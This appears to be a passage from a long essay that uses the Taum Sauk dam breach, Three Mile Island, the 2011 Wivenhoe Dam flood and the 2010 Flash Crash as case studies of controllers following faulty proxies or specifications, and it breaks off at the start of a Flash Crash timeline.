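One pump started at 22:33 and the other at 23:13. A few minutes later, with both running, the reading fell by a foot and a half in a minute. Twenty minutes after that, the gauge showed about a foot more than before the drop, although the pumps should have raised the water by about three feet in that time. The pipes had probably moved again. The computer recorded these figures, but its program had no rule to raise an alarm when the level changed at an implausible rate.

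Another instrument had already shown the error. A pressure gauge in the power plant, on the pipe between the reservoirs, can also indicate the upper reservoir's level when the machines are idle. On the morning of 13 December it read 1,595.88 feet, while the sensors in the reservoir read 1,591.68. That night the plant used the sensors' lower reading to control pumping.

At 04:39 the computer stopped one pump at an indicated 1,591.6 feet, as programmed, and the other kept running. FERC estimates that water began to spill over the lowest part of the wall at about 04:55, while Hendron and colleagues estimate about 05:07. At 05:15, at an indicated 1,593.7 feet, an operator at the remote station stopped the last pump by hand, following an instruction to stop it just before the automatic shutoff. The program would have kept the pump on for another four or five minutes. The operator was relying on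 the same false level reading as the program.

By then the dam was failing. The overflow washed away rock at the foot of the wall, sections of the wall fell, and a gap about 700 feet wide opened in the dam. The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The flow peaked at about 273,000 cubic feet per second (7,700 m³/s), nine times the figure in the plant's emergency plan.

The water destroyed the house of the superintendent of Johnson's Shut-Ins State Park, who was inside with his wife and three children, aged seven months, three years and five years. It carried family members up to a quarter of a mile. All of them survived, but the children reached hospital in critical condition. The flood also trapped several drivers on a nearby road and wrecked the park's campground, where hardly anyone was staying in December.

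St. Louis Public Radio (2007) reported that the plant had no staff on site that night. At 05:40, when the upper reservoir had almost emptied, the remote operator phoned the plant's superintendent about strange readings.

The town of Lesterville, a few miles downstream, escaped because the pumps had taken their water from the lower reservoir, leaving it nearly empty and able to catch most of what came down the mountain. At Lesterville the river rose by about two feet and stayed within its banks.

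### A backup above the top of the wall

The plant had a backup system for stopping the pumps. Two electrical probes hung near the top of the reservoir, one slightly higher than the other. Water conducts electricity, so a wet probe would complete a circuit and signal the computer to stop the pumps immediately. The probes did not use the pressure sensors, so a false pressure reading could not affect them.

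When the probes were installed in November 2004, they were at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, and either could stop the pumps. On 30 November the lower one stopped a pump while the gauge showed only 1,595 feet. Staff attributed stops like this to waves. The next day a contract engineer changed the program so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds before it could stop the pumps. In February 2005 he changed it again so that both probes had to be wet. He later suggested that he had only wanted to match a similar change to the low-water probes.

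Somebody also raised the probes. On 30 September 2005, staff found them at about 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 feet. Investigators never established who moved them, when or why.

| Point | Elevation in feet |
|---|---|
| Automatic stop for the last pump, by the gauge | 1,594.0 |
| Probes at installation | 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,596.99 |
| Top of the wall where the dam broke | about 1,597.4 |
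| Lower probe in December 2005 | 1,597.4 |
| Upper probe in December 2005 | 1,597.7 |
| Top of the wall beside the probes | about 1,598 |

The lower and upper probes were therefore about 5 and 8 inches above the lowest point of the wall. One pump raises the full reservoir by a foot in roughly 15 minutes. Even if no water had escaped, the water would have taken about ten minutes to rise from that point to the upper probe, plus the minute's delay. The escaping water slowed the rise, and Hendron and colleagues conclude that the reservoir probably never reached the upper probe. The lower probe may have become wet, but it could no longer stop a pump or sound an alarm by itself.

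The emergency probes hung 7 and 4 inches below the top of the wall beside them, so their position would not have looked wrong to someone standing there. But the wall was a foot lower on another side of the reservoir, which put both probes above the top of the wall on that side. In an email of 7 October, an employee pointed out that the high water of 27 September should have touched the lower probe. He offered to lower the probes, but added that he thought they had been set that high deliberately, to stop ordinary waves from causing nuisance shutdowns.

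The delay mattered least of the three changes, because one pump raises the water only about three quarters of an inch in a minute. FERC calculates that if either probe could still have stopped the pumps, with a delay of 10 seconds, the lower one would have limited the water going over the wall to a depth of 3.6 inches, even at its raised position. Where the dam broke, the wall was about as high as that probe, so this might have been just enough to prevent the breach.

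### Broken equipment or a bad specification?

One could reasonably object that this accident had little to do with objectives, since some supports broke, managers put off the repair, and a badly built dam washed away. In its *Order Receiving Staff Report* (2007), the Missouri Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, acknowledged receiving an investigation in which its staff blamed the company's management.

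AmerenUE knew for more than two months that its gauge could read low, and kept pumping. It had no formal procedure for changing or testing its control software. The dam's construction also mattered, as a comparison with Cabin Creek in Colorado suggests. Cabin Creek is another pumped storage plant from the 1960s without a spillway, and its pumps once overfilled the upper reservoir too, but the dam survived. Hendron and colleagues attribute this largely to the dam's clean, compacted rock. Much of Taum Sauk's dam was loose rock mixed with sand and finer material, and it eroded easily.

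The fault at Taum Sauk was in the gauge rather than the setpoint. The program let the pumps run until the reading reached 1,594 feet, and the reading never went higher, but the water ended up more than three feet above that level. AmerenUE's staff meant a real water level, as their remark about the reservoir walls makes clear. Rewording the setpoint wouldn't have helped, because a true level of 1,594 feet was safe for everybody. The controller did meet its objective as measured, but every controller works from readings, so a thermostat with a broken thermometer would also meet its objective in that sense, and any faulty sensor would count as a failure of specification. The invented dam is different because a true level of 50 metres there floods the city in a storm.

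The broken supports caused the gauge's error, but people decided how much error the instructions could tolerate. After 7 October, the figure of 1,594 feet included a correction for the gauge, which staff knew was unreliable. That correction relied on the error staying below three feet, even though the supports were failing. Paul C. Rizzo Associates consider the two-foot cut too small for that much uncertainty.

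The backup is the strongest evidence of a bad specification, because nothing in it broke that night. In tests after the collapse, the probes and their relays worked in clear and muddy water, at different temperatures and with ice on them. While water ran over the wall, the program waited, as instructed, for both probes to stay wet for a minute. In Leveson's strict sense, the backup did not fail, because it met its requirements, which were wrong. Paul C. Rizzo Associates think the probes would probably have prevented the collapse if they had been left at their original heights.

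Bad management is compatible with this explanation. People working for the company set the heights, the delay and the logic, and poor procedures explain how the settings could become useless without anyone noticing. The objection is right that a gauge had broken, but it is wrong about the backup, where a bad specification allowed that fault to destroy the dam.

### Three Mile Island: an accurate reading of the wrong thing

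On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The controllers in this case were people, and the gauge they followed was probably working.

The water that cools such a reactor is between 500 and 600 degrees Fahrenheit, and only high pressure keeps it from boiling. A tank of water and steam called the pressurizer maintains that pressure. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that operators were carefully trained to watch the water level in this tank. The level was a proxy for the amount of water in the whole system. A high enough level meant that there was enough water, and a low one meant that the plant needed more. Operators also worried about the plant "going solid", which means that the pressurizer fills completely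 with water, leaving no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure.

About two minutes into the accident, the pressure dropped sharply. Emergency pumps came on automatically and pushed about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. Yet the level in the pressurizer kept rising. The water in the reactor was getting hotter and expanding, and at lower pressure some of it could turn to steam, which takes up far more room and pushes water into the pressurizer. The operators took the high level to mean there was plenty of water, so they cut the emergency flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. For long periods, water did not cover much of the reactor's core, which was severely damaged.

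The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, investigated for six months. It concluded that, despite the stuck valve, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

People at first suspected that the level gauge was faulty, but its reading was probably correct, according to the American Institute of Physics' account of the commission's findings. The operators could have recognised the leak from the pressure, which was falling while the temperature of the cooling water stayed constant. They did not realise their mistake for more than four hours.

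The error at Three Mile Island differed from the one at Taum Sauk, where the controller used the right variable, the height of the water against the wall, but got a false reading of it. At Three Mile Island, the gauge correctly showed the level in the pressurizer, but that level no longer indicated how much water was in the reactor. Kletz's firefighting supply had the same fault, because pressure in a line was used to indicate whether water was available.

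The remedies differ too. A second gauge can expose a false reading. At Taum Sauk, anyone who compared the gauge with the second one in the power plant could have seen the error. At Three Mile Island, a second level gauge in the pressurizer would have agreed with the first and made the operators more confident in their mistake. They needed to check a different quantity and to know when the usual one stops being a good proxy.

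Other investigations named operator error as the fundamental cause. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island accepted that the operators had made the accident much worse, but thought this explanation was incomplete. Their training had given too little attention to serious accidents, and the written procedures were so confusing that operators could read them as calling for the actions they took. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier had described a similar incident in which operators mistakenly turned off emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent no new ones. The commission also thought that the industry and its regulator had come to treat another proxy, compliance with the rules, as the same thing as safety.

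### What a protection layer has to be independent of

In engineering, a protection layer is a separate device that stops a process at a limit. It has to be independent of the controller and its sensors, or one fault can disable both. The probes at Taum Sauk seemed to meet this requirement. Paul C. Rizzo Associates surmise that AmerenUE may have kept pumping after October partly because it believed the probes would stop the pumps if the gauge got worse. But the probes depended on the control system in less obvious ways.

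Both sets of instruments relied on the same kind of software. Paul C. Rizzo Associates found that both worked through the same logic controller, with no other path to shut down the pumps if it failed. FERC describes several linked computers, two of which were each connected to one probe. On either account, an ordinary edit to the plant's software could disable the protection. In September 2005 someone left two letters out of a signal's name, and the probes could no longer stop one of the two pumps. This did not affect the accident, because that pump had already stopped.

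The people who controlled the probes were also mainly responsible for keeping the plant running. An emergency stop puts heavy stress on the tunnel and the machinery, so operators had good reason to avoid unnecessary ones. During thunderstorms in 2005, the computer recorded several false one-second alarms from the upper probe when the water was nowhere near it. But each change that prevented a false stop also made a necessary one less likely. Paul C. Rizzo Associates argue that AmerenUE should have separated the instruments for operating the plant from those for protecting the dam. If pumping brought the water too close to the probes, the plant should have lowered the level at which the pumps normally stopped and left the probes where they were. Nobody should have changed the probes without advice from people who understood dam safety.

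A limit also needs the right reference point. The probes' distance from the top of the wall beside them did not matter to the dam's safety, because water would spill over the lowest point first. Separate sensors and software would not have corrected the wrong reference point. Someone had to compare the probes' height with a survey of the wall, and AmerenUE had measured the lowest point in November 2004, the same month it installed the probes.

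At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically, so the operators' misunderstanding did not affect them at first. But the operators then cut the flow because of the same level reading that had already misled them. Preventing them from doing so would have saved the core. In another emergency, though, the operators might be right to intervene. A compromise is to let people override a protection layer only after they have checked a different measurement, which here would have been the falling pressure. Engineers who put limits around a learned controller have to make similar choices.

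A spillway would have been the most independent protection for Taum Sauk. It needs no sensor, software or electricity, and nobody can quickly raise it a few inches to avoid a nuisance shutdown. Water that reaches its edge flows out along a channel that can withstand it. Taum Sauk had no spillway, so the water went over the lowest part of the wall and fell on loose rock.

### The four questions

The first question has no single answer for Taum Sauk, because the ordinary controls missed the actual water level that AmerenUE wanted, while the backup did what its settings required. Three Mile Island is less clear. The operators were trying to follow the rule about the pressurizer, but its level had already risen too high, so they met their objective only on a generous reading. They were trained, but they aren't a learned controller in the sense used for programs, because their instructors taught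 them a rule that other people had written.

| Case | Objective met? | Result wanted? | What found the behaviour | Learned controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taum Sauk, ordinary controls | By the gauge, yes; by the real water level, no | No | The designers' own rule, with a false reading | No |
| Taum Sauk, backup probes | Yes, no stop until both probes had been wet for a minute | No | The rule as staff and contractors had changed it | No |
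| Three Mile Island, operators | Only in part, since they cut the flow but the level was already high | No | A rule from training, which the operators chose to follow | No |

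## Following the manual in a flood: Wivenhoe Dam and Brisbane, 2011

In January 2011 a flood covered large parts of Brisbane, the capital of Queensland, Australia, and of nearby Ipswich. Much of the water came through the gates of Wivenhoe Dam, which four engineers took turns controlling. They had accurate gauges and a written manual that, as in the worked example, ranked protecting the dam above protecting the city. Lawyers and engineers still argued for more than ten years over whether the four had followed the manual.

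Wivenhoe stands on the Brisbane River upstream of the city. A smaller dam, Somerset, empties into its lake, and a public authority called Seqwater owns both. Together the two dams catch water from about half of the river's basin. The other half drains into the river below them, mainly through Lockyer Creek and the Bremer River, and the engineers can't hold that water back. According to Seqwater's *Wivenhoe Dam and Somerset Dam Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2021), a later edition of the engineers' manual, a release takes about 16 hours to reach Moggill, the last gauge before Brisbane. The engineers must therefore choose a release before they know how high the river will be when the water arrives.

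### One lake for two purposes

*Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (New South Wales Court of Appeal, 2021) describes the dam's two main purposes as opposed. A dam used only to supply water would be kept as full as possible for as much of the time as possible, while one used only to control floods would be kept empty.

Queensland handled the conflict by setting a full supply level of 67 metres. Below that level, the lake held 1,165 million cubic metres of water for people to use. The space above it was for floods and was supposed to be empty between storms. Up to 75.5 metres, that space could hold about the same amount, 1,160 million cubic metres.

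The dam would probably collapse if the water reached 80 metres and ran over the top. To prevent this, a second spillway has three earth banks, called fuse plugs, that wash away when the lake gets too high, the lowest at about 75.7 metres. Taum Sauk lacked this kind of protection, but using it has drawbacks. Once the first plug has gone, up to about 1,900 m³/s pours out, and nobody can stop the flow until the lake is back at 67 metres. If the second goes too, the flow exceeds 5,400 m³/s, enough to flood Brisbane and Ipswich by itself. The dam can't store another flood until someone rebuilds the plugs.

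### The manual of 2009

The flood engineers had drafted their own manual, with help from officials in the state's environment department, whose chief executive approved it. The edition in force during the flood dated from November 2009. It had five objectives, in order of importance:

1. Keep the dams structurally safe.
2. Give urban areas the best possible protection from flooding.
3. Disrupt rural life along the rivers as little as possible.
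4. Finish the flood with the lake at full supply level.
5. Limit the harm to plants and animals along the river.

To put these into practice, the engineers had four strategies. Their choice depended mainly on how high they expected the lake to rise.

| Strategy | Expected peak of the lake | Main concern | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Below 68.5 m | Keeping rural bridges open | 1,900 m³/s from the dam |
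| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | Transition from the bridges to the city | 3,500 m³/s at Lowood, just below Lockyer Creek |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | Protecting the city | 4,000 m³/s at Moggill |
| W4 | Above 74 m | Protecting the dam | None |

W1 had several steps, starting at 110 m³/s, and each kept particular bridges above water. The limit for W3 was the manual's estimate of the flow at which damage in the city would begin.

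The engineers were supposed to consider the five objectives in order under every strategy, but under W1 their main concern was supposed to be the bridges, which came third on the list. These two instructions are consistent only if the city is safe whenever the lake is likely to stay below 68.5 metres. The expected lake level was therefore a proxy for the danger to the city, and much of the later argument was about how to calculate that level.

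The strategies also set upper limits on the flow but no lower limits, so the engineers couldn't tell from the ranking of the city above the bridges whether to release water early or hold it back.

### From 2 to 12 January

The wettest December on record had soaked the ground. On 2 January the lake was down to 67.1 metres, and the engineer on duty ended the flood operations that had been running since December. Closing the gates also let volunteers try to return stranded fish to the lake.

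The engineers declared a new flood event at 7 a.m. on 6 January. The manual did not allow them to open the gates until the lake passed 67.25 metres, and they began releasing water late in the afternoon of 7 January. They were releasing 940 m³/s by the next morning and around 1,300 m³/s for most of 8 and 9 January, within the limit for W1.

The rain became extreme from 9 January. The case study *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)* rates it as more intense than engineers expect once in about 2,000 years. Inflow to the lake exceeded 10,000 m³/s on two separate days and stayed above 5,000 m³/s for 13 hours in a row. If 8,000 m³/s flows in and the engineers release 3,000 m³/s, the lake takes about 41 hours to rise from 68.5 to 74 metres, the full range in which protecting the city was the first priority.

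The engineers increased the releases at 7 p.m. on 9 January. At 8 a.m. on 11 January they expected the lake to pass 74 metres and switched to W4, which meant they could no longer avoid serious flooding in the city. The lake peaked at 74.97 metres according to Seqwater's report on the flood, or 75.06 metres according to its 2021 manual. Either way, the peak was about 70 centimetres below the first fuse plug.

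Brisbane and Ipswich flooded on 11 and 12 January. The flow at Moggill peaked at roughly 10,000 m³/s, two and a half times the limit for W3. Seqwater estimates that flows between 7,000 and 10,000 m³/s flood the land of more than 10,000 homes and businesses, based on the buildings there in 2017. The floods of that December and January killed 33 people and caused about 2.4 billion Australian dollars in damage. *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)* attributes none of the deaths to how the engineers ran the dams.

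### Which strategy were they using?

In its official report, published in March 2011, Seqwater stated that the engineers had moved from W1 to W3 at 8 a.m. on 8 January and had skipped W2 because it made no sense in the circumstances.

The explanation rested on a real contradiction in the manual. According to its flowchart, engineers who expected the lake to peak between 68.5 and 74 metres had to use W2 if they also expected less than 3,500 m³/s at Lowood and less than 4,000 at Moggill. Otherwise they had to use W3. But the description of W2, four pages later, also required the flow at each gauge to stay below its natural peak, the highest flow there without water from the dam.

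On the morning of 8 January the natural peaks were 530 m³/s at Lowood and 770 at Moggill, and the dam alone was already releasing 940 m³/s. To follow W2 as described, the engineers would have had to start closing the gates while the lake was rising. W1 no longer applied, because they expected the lake to pass 68.5 metres. If they expected the river to stay below the two thresholds, the flowchart ruled out W3 as well, and none of the four strategies fitted.

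The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry, which the state government set up within a week of the flood, compared the report with emails, spreadsheets of gate movements and the engineers' own updates from those days. It concluded that the engineers had not considered leaving W1 until the afternoon of 9 January, more than a day later than the report claimed. Even then, they described themselves as on the boundary between W1 and W2, not in W3. Nobody recorded a change of strategy when the releases increased that evening. The inquiry found that the engineers had breached the manual on 8 and 9 January, and that the report was a reconstruction of the strategies they should have used.

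No one could tell from the gate settings which strategy the engineers were following, because a release of 1,300 m³/s was below the upper limit of every strategy. An engineer protecting bridges might have chosen the same settings as one protecting the city.

At the inquiry's suggestion, Queensland's misconduct watchdog, the CMC, investigated whether the engineers had lied. It cleared them in August 2012 and blamed the confusion on a conflicting and badly drafted manual. That is a plausible excuse for the muddled records, but neither the CMC's conclusion nor the inquiry's finding about the report shows whether the releases were right.

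### How much of the flood could anyone have prevented?

The inquiry also hired a flood consultant, who concluded that the engineers had operated the dams nearly as well as possible. Another firm, Sinclair Knight Merz, estimated that the two dams had made the flood in Brisbane between 1.5 and 3 metres shallower. *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)* reports both findings. The second compares the flood with what would have happened without the dams, which is a low standard for judging the engineers, because an almost empty dam would have lowered the flood however badly they ran it.

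In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court of New South Wales found that releases from Wivenhoe made up between 39 and 51 percent of the peak flow at Moggill. Of 10,000 m³/s, roughly 4,900 to 6,100 therefore came from elsewhere. Even if the dam had released nothing that reached Moggill at the peak, the flow there would have been above the 4,000 m³/s at which damage was supposed to begin. Some flooding was certain under any manual, but the amount still mattered. Seqwater estimated that over 1,000 properties would flood at flows between 4,000 and 7,000 m³/s, and over 10,000 in the next range up.

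If the engineers had released 3,000 m³/s on 8 and 9 January instead of 1,300, they would have let out about 294 million cubic metres more water over the 48 hours. Near the top of the lake, that volume equals roughly 1.8 metres of lake level. If nothing else had changed, the lake would have peaked at about 73.2 metres, and the engineers would never have needed W4.

This would have put the rural bridges under water before the worst of the rain fell. Together with the natural peak expected on 8 January, a release of 3,000 m³/s would have produced a flow of 3,770 m³/s at Moggill. That is within the limit for W3, but Seqwater now expects flows between 3,000 and 4,000 m³/s to flood several hundred properties. The engineers would have been flooding buildings on purpose because of a forecast. The inquiry thought, with hindsight, that larger releases might have been justified from the afternoon of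 9 January, when the engineers could also have stopped worrying about the bridges. It accepted that this meant relying on very uncertain forecasts.

### The trial: negligence over forecasts and bridges

Rodriguez & Sons, whose sporting goods shop in Brisbane flooded on 12 January, sued the four engineers' employers on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. Two of the engineers worked for Seqwater, one for the state-owned company SunWater and one for the State of Queensland. A court in the neighbouring state of New South Wales heard the case and applied Queensland law. Its November 2019 judgment is more than 1,500 pages long.

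The company's lawyers made three main complaints:

- The engineers based their releases on rain that had already fallen and in effect ignored the forecasts.
- They put keeping the bridges open ahead of reducing the risk to the city.
- They planned releases many days ahead, which would work only if little rain fell downstream of the dams in the meantime.

The judge agreed that the engineers had been negligent. He found that the manual required them to use forecasts when choosing a strategy, and to give protecting urban areas from flooding priority over keeping bridges open. He called their conduct "systemic failures to apply the Manual that they had drafted" and did not accept that they had made reasonable mistakes under pressure. Three of the four engineers gave evidence, but they could remember little of what they had been thinking, and he treated many of their explanations as later attempts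 to justify themselves.

Dr Christensen, the company's flood expert, ran ten simulations of the dam to show what competent engineers would have done. The judge accepted three. One began on 2 January and lowered the lake well below full supply level before the storm, much as the invented controller could do with its forecast, and the shop stayed dry. The other two began on 8 January.

The judge also held that the engineers had to calculate the expected lake level as if the gates were closed, even while they were releasing water. His main reason was that any other method is circular, because the strategy limits the releases, the releases affect how high the lake will get, and that height determines the strategy. For example, if the lake would reach 68.8 metres with the releases that W1 allows, the engineers would have to use W3. But the larger releases under W3 might keep the lake to 68.2 metres,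 and then they would have to use W1 again.

Assuming closed gates removes the circularity, but it also overstates the flood. Releasing 1,300 m³/s for one day removes 112 million cubic metres from the lake, or about 94 centimetres of lake level at that height. An engineer who expects a peak of 68.4 metres with the gates open has to record about 69.3, which shifts the main concern from the bridges to the city. Over the four days the forecasts covered, the difference is at least four times as large. The judge's findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January depended on this assumption.

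### The appeal: reading the manual by its purpose

Seqwater appealed and won in September 2021. The New South Wales Court of Appeal held, first, that the trial judge had used the wrong legal test by asking whether the engineers took reasonable care. Under Queensland law, a public authority is liable only if its decision was so unreasonable that no authority in its position could properly consider it reasonable. An authority can therefore make a mistake that a careful engineer would have avoided without being liable.

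The appeal judges also read the manual differently, as a practical document written by engineers for engineers, full of slips in grammar, which its users had to interpret according to its purpose. One part of W4 was meant to stop the lake from breaching the first fuse plug, but its wording applied when the lake was above 75.5 metres. The judges took this to mean a *predicted* level above 75.5 metres, because otherwise the instruction would be nearly useless. A program that followed the wording literally would not have acted to protect the plug until the lake was 20 centimetres below it.

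They rejected the assumption of closed gates for a similar reason. The limits of 3,500 and 4,000 m³/s are actual flows at which buildings flood, so it would be strange to choose between W2 and W3 by calculating the flow in a river that receives no water from the dam. Engineers can deal with the circularity by trying a set of releases in a model, seeing how high the lake gets, checking whether the result fits the strategy, and adjusting. The defendants had pointed out that nearly all the expert witnesses considered this normal practice. Without the assumption of closed gates, the evidence no longer showed that the engineers had to choose the strategies that the trial judge preferred.

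The appeal judges also found that the decision to stop releasing water on 2 January was not negligent. The trial judge had found it negligent because the lake was still 10 centimetres above full supply level and more rain was on the way. The appeal judges said that the manual worked in steps of 25 centimetres, that nobody can read the level of a large lake exactly, and that the forecasts did not predict significant rain. Their finding removed the basis for the simulation that began on 2 January, in which the shop did not flood.

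The two courts agreed, however, that the engineers had to take forecast rain into account when they estimated the lake's peak, which the appeal judges found clear from the manual's wording. But the manual left open how much weight to give a forecast, which was a matter for professional judgment. The appeal judges also considered that the senior engineer, who set the strategy, worked for SunWater, and that Seqwater's two engineers had followed his lead.

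The ruling established that the engineers' decisions were not so unreasonable that Seqwater had to pay, and that even a departure from the manual would not have been enough by itself to make it liable. The engineers could have met that standard without running the dam well. The ruling did not help the other two defendants, Queensland and SunWater, which had agreed in February 2021 to pay 440 million Australian dollars. The trial judge had held them together responsible for half of the losses. The flood victims took their case against Seqwater to the High Court of Australia, where it was still pending in March 2022.

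### Would a different manual have done better?

After the flood, Seqwater and the state government tested other ways of running the dams. In a study that led to a major revision of the manual in 2014, Seqwater simulated more than 5,000 possible floods as well as historical ones. Seqwater reports that no set of rules was best for all of them. Any significant change improved the outcome in some floods and worsened it in others, depending on how much rain fell, where and when. Seqwater was being sued over its old rules at the time, so it had reason to favor this result, but the inquiry's consultant had come to the same conclusion in 2011.

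The revised manual has a different order of priorities, and not the one that a flooded city might expect:

| Priority | 2009 manual | 2021 manual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety of the dams | Safety of the dams |
| 2 | Protecting urban areas | Full water supply at the end of the flood |
| 3 | Rural life | Reducing floods downstream |
| 4 | Lake at full supply level at the end | River environment |
| 5 | Plants and animals along the river | |

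Reducing floods has dropped from second priority to third, below water supply. The change has limited practical effect because the lake still has separate space for each. The ranking affects only the water below full supply level, which the engineers may not release before a storm on the basis of a forecast alone. A government minister can temporarily declare a lower full supply level, and the engineers then work from that level. This moves the choice between drinking water and flood protection from the engineer on duty to a politician. The inquiry had recommended something similar when it found that weighing such trade-offs was the state government's responsibility.

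The rules on forecasts have become stricter too. Engineers must now calculate releases from rain that has already fallen, much the same practice for which the trial judge had condemned them. They may use forecasts to get a general idea of what is coming and to judge whether the rain is nearly over, but not to work out how much to release. Seqwater's reason is that forecasts are too unreliable to guarantee a full water supply afterwards.

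Other changes are more likely to help the city. A curve replaces W2 and W3, linking the lake's expected peak to a target flow at Moggill, so that engineers accept a higher river as the lake fills. Like the penalty in the worked example, it trades lake level against river flow, at a rate set in advance on a chart. This removes the sudden switch from protecting bridges to protecting the city, and the contradiction about natural peaks. Engineers must also plan by trial and error, taking their own releases into account, which settles the argument about closed gates.

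But the new rules probably would not have changed much on 8 January 2011. As long as engineers expect the lake to stay within 3 metres of full supply level, they still aim to keep two important bridges open. Those bridges go under at a flow between 1,500 and 2,000 m³/s, a range that includes the old W1 limit of 1,900 m³/s.

The 2021 manual lowers full supply level from 67 metres to 65.9, the change that depends least on anyone's interpretation. This adds 114 million cubic metres of room for floods, more than a third of what the engineers would have gained from two days of much larger releases in 2011. They have this room before every storm, whatever the forecast, as long as nobody fills it first. However, it leaves that much less water stored for dry years.

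### Did the engineers meet their objective?

The releases under W4 are the easier ones to classify. Nobody wanted Brisbane to flood, but the manual ranked a flooded city as a better outcome than a collapsed dam, and the dam held. The flood was therefore a foreseen and accepted harm, unlike the one in the invented example, where the owners had forgotten the city.

| Case | Objective met? | Result wanted? | What found the behaviour | Learned controller? |
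|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wivenhoe, 8 and 9 January | Disputed | No | The engineers' judgment, under rules they had helped to write | No |
| Wivenhoe under W4, from 11 January | Yes, the dam held | No, but accepted as the lesser harm | The manual's ranking | No |

The two days before the worst of the flood come closer to specification gaming. If W1 still applied, the engineers met its requirements by keeping releases under 1,900 m³/s and protecting the bridges, but the city lost storage it would soon need. However, the inquiry found that they had breached the manual on those days, and the trial judge found that they had prioritized the bridges against its instructions. On either finding they missed their objective, so the case fails the first question. The appeal judges thought several readings of the manual were reasonable. Specification gaming needs an objective with a literal meaning that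 the controller can satisfy, and ten years of argument didn't establish what the 2009 manual literally required on 8 January.

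## A selling program told to watch only volume: the Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund manager in Kansas, gave a computer program a far shorter set of instructions than the Wivenhoe manual. The program had to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". It started at 2:32 p.m., when US stock indices were already more than 4 percent down on the day. Within a quarter of an hour they fell another 5 to 6 percent, then recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the Flash Crash.

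The wording and figures come from a joint report published that September by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a Can Turtles Fly blog post, reprints the report's summary and parts of a New York Times article that names the seller.

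The contract was the E-mini, a future whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because if share prices fall, the gain on the futures makes up for the loss on the shares. Waddell & Reed said it was worried that Europe's debt crisis would spread to the United States. Its 75,000 contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

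Waddell & Reed had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. For that sale it combined manual trading with several programs that took price, time and volume into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May it used one program from Barclays Capital, which it had set to follow volume alone, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

### Why volume seemed a good guide

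Placing a very large sell order all at once pushes the price down, because the seller uses up the best offers to buy and then has to accept worse ones. Sellers therefore split such orders into small pieces. According to aiCIO, a magazine for large investors, Waddell & Reed's program kept to a 9 percent share of trading to avoid lowering the price.

The firm needed to know how many contracts other people would buy near the current price, which traders call liquidity. Volume is an easily measured proxy for liquidity. On ordinary days a busy market usually has more buyers, so the same sale moves the price less. A program that follows volume also automatically sells more slowly when trading is thin.

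On an ordinary day, the instruction would have produced a fairly slow sale. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, covers E-mini trading on 6 May and the three days before it. A set of slides with the same title, on the same four days, gives an average daily volume of about 2.4 million contracts for the first three. Spread evenly over a 405-minute session, that is about 5,900 contracts a minute, of which 9 percent is about 530. At that rate the program would have needed about two hours and 20 minutes. To finish in 20 minutes, it needed trading volume to be about seven times as high.

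By the afternoon of 6 May, volume was no longer a good guide to liquidity. Between the early morning and 2:30 p.m., the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market fell from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Yet volume was very high that day, as CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton noted in his statement on the report (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

### How resale made the program sell faster

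Many of the program's first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold contracts for long. The joint report found that these firms together seldom held more than three or four thousand contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300, then began to sell it while the program was still selling. When they couldn't find enough other buyers, they sold to each other, which the report compares to passing round a hot potato. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with.

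Each resale counted towards volume, so the program sold faster. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. Suppose also that buyers who intend to keep their contracts will buy up to 1,000 a minute from the program at about the current price. They then buy all 900.

Now suppose fast traders start reselling contracts to each other, and volume doubles to 20,000 with no additional lasting buyers. The program then sells 1,800 contracts a minute, 800 more than the lasting buyers will take. If the fast traders are willing to hold 4,000 in total, they reach their limit after five minutes. After that, the price has to fall until it attracts new buyers.

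The program's own sales can cause the rise in volume. Let $k$ be the number of times each contract it sells changes hands before reaching a lasting buyer, including the first sale. All other trading stays at 10,000 contracts a minute. If the program sells $s_t$ contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

$$s_{t+1}=0.09\,(10{,}000+k\,s_t)$$

When $k=1$, the selling rate settles at about 989 contracts a minute, which the lasting buyers can still absorb. It settles at about 1,636 when $k=5$ and at 9,000 when $k=10$. Above about $k=11.1$ it never settles, because each contract sold leads to the sale of more than one contract in the following minute. The program then sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell.

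The mechanism is not in much doubt, though the real market was more complicated than this. Pete Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, also says in his slides (*High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*) that the surge in volume sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

The engineers at Wivenhoe also had to base their releases on a number that those releases changed, the level of the lake. But a larger release lowers the lake and so reduces the need for further releases, whereas a larger sale in the E-mini market could raise the volume and so lead the program to sell even more.

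### The fall, the pause and the recovery

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
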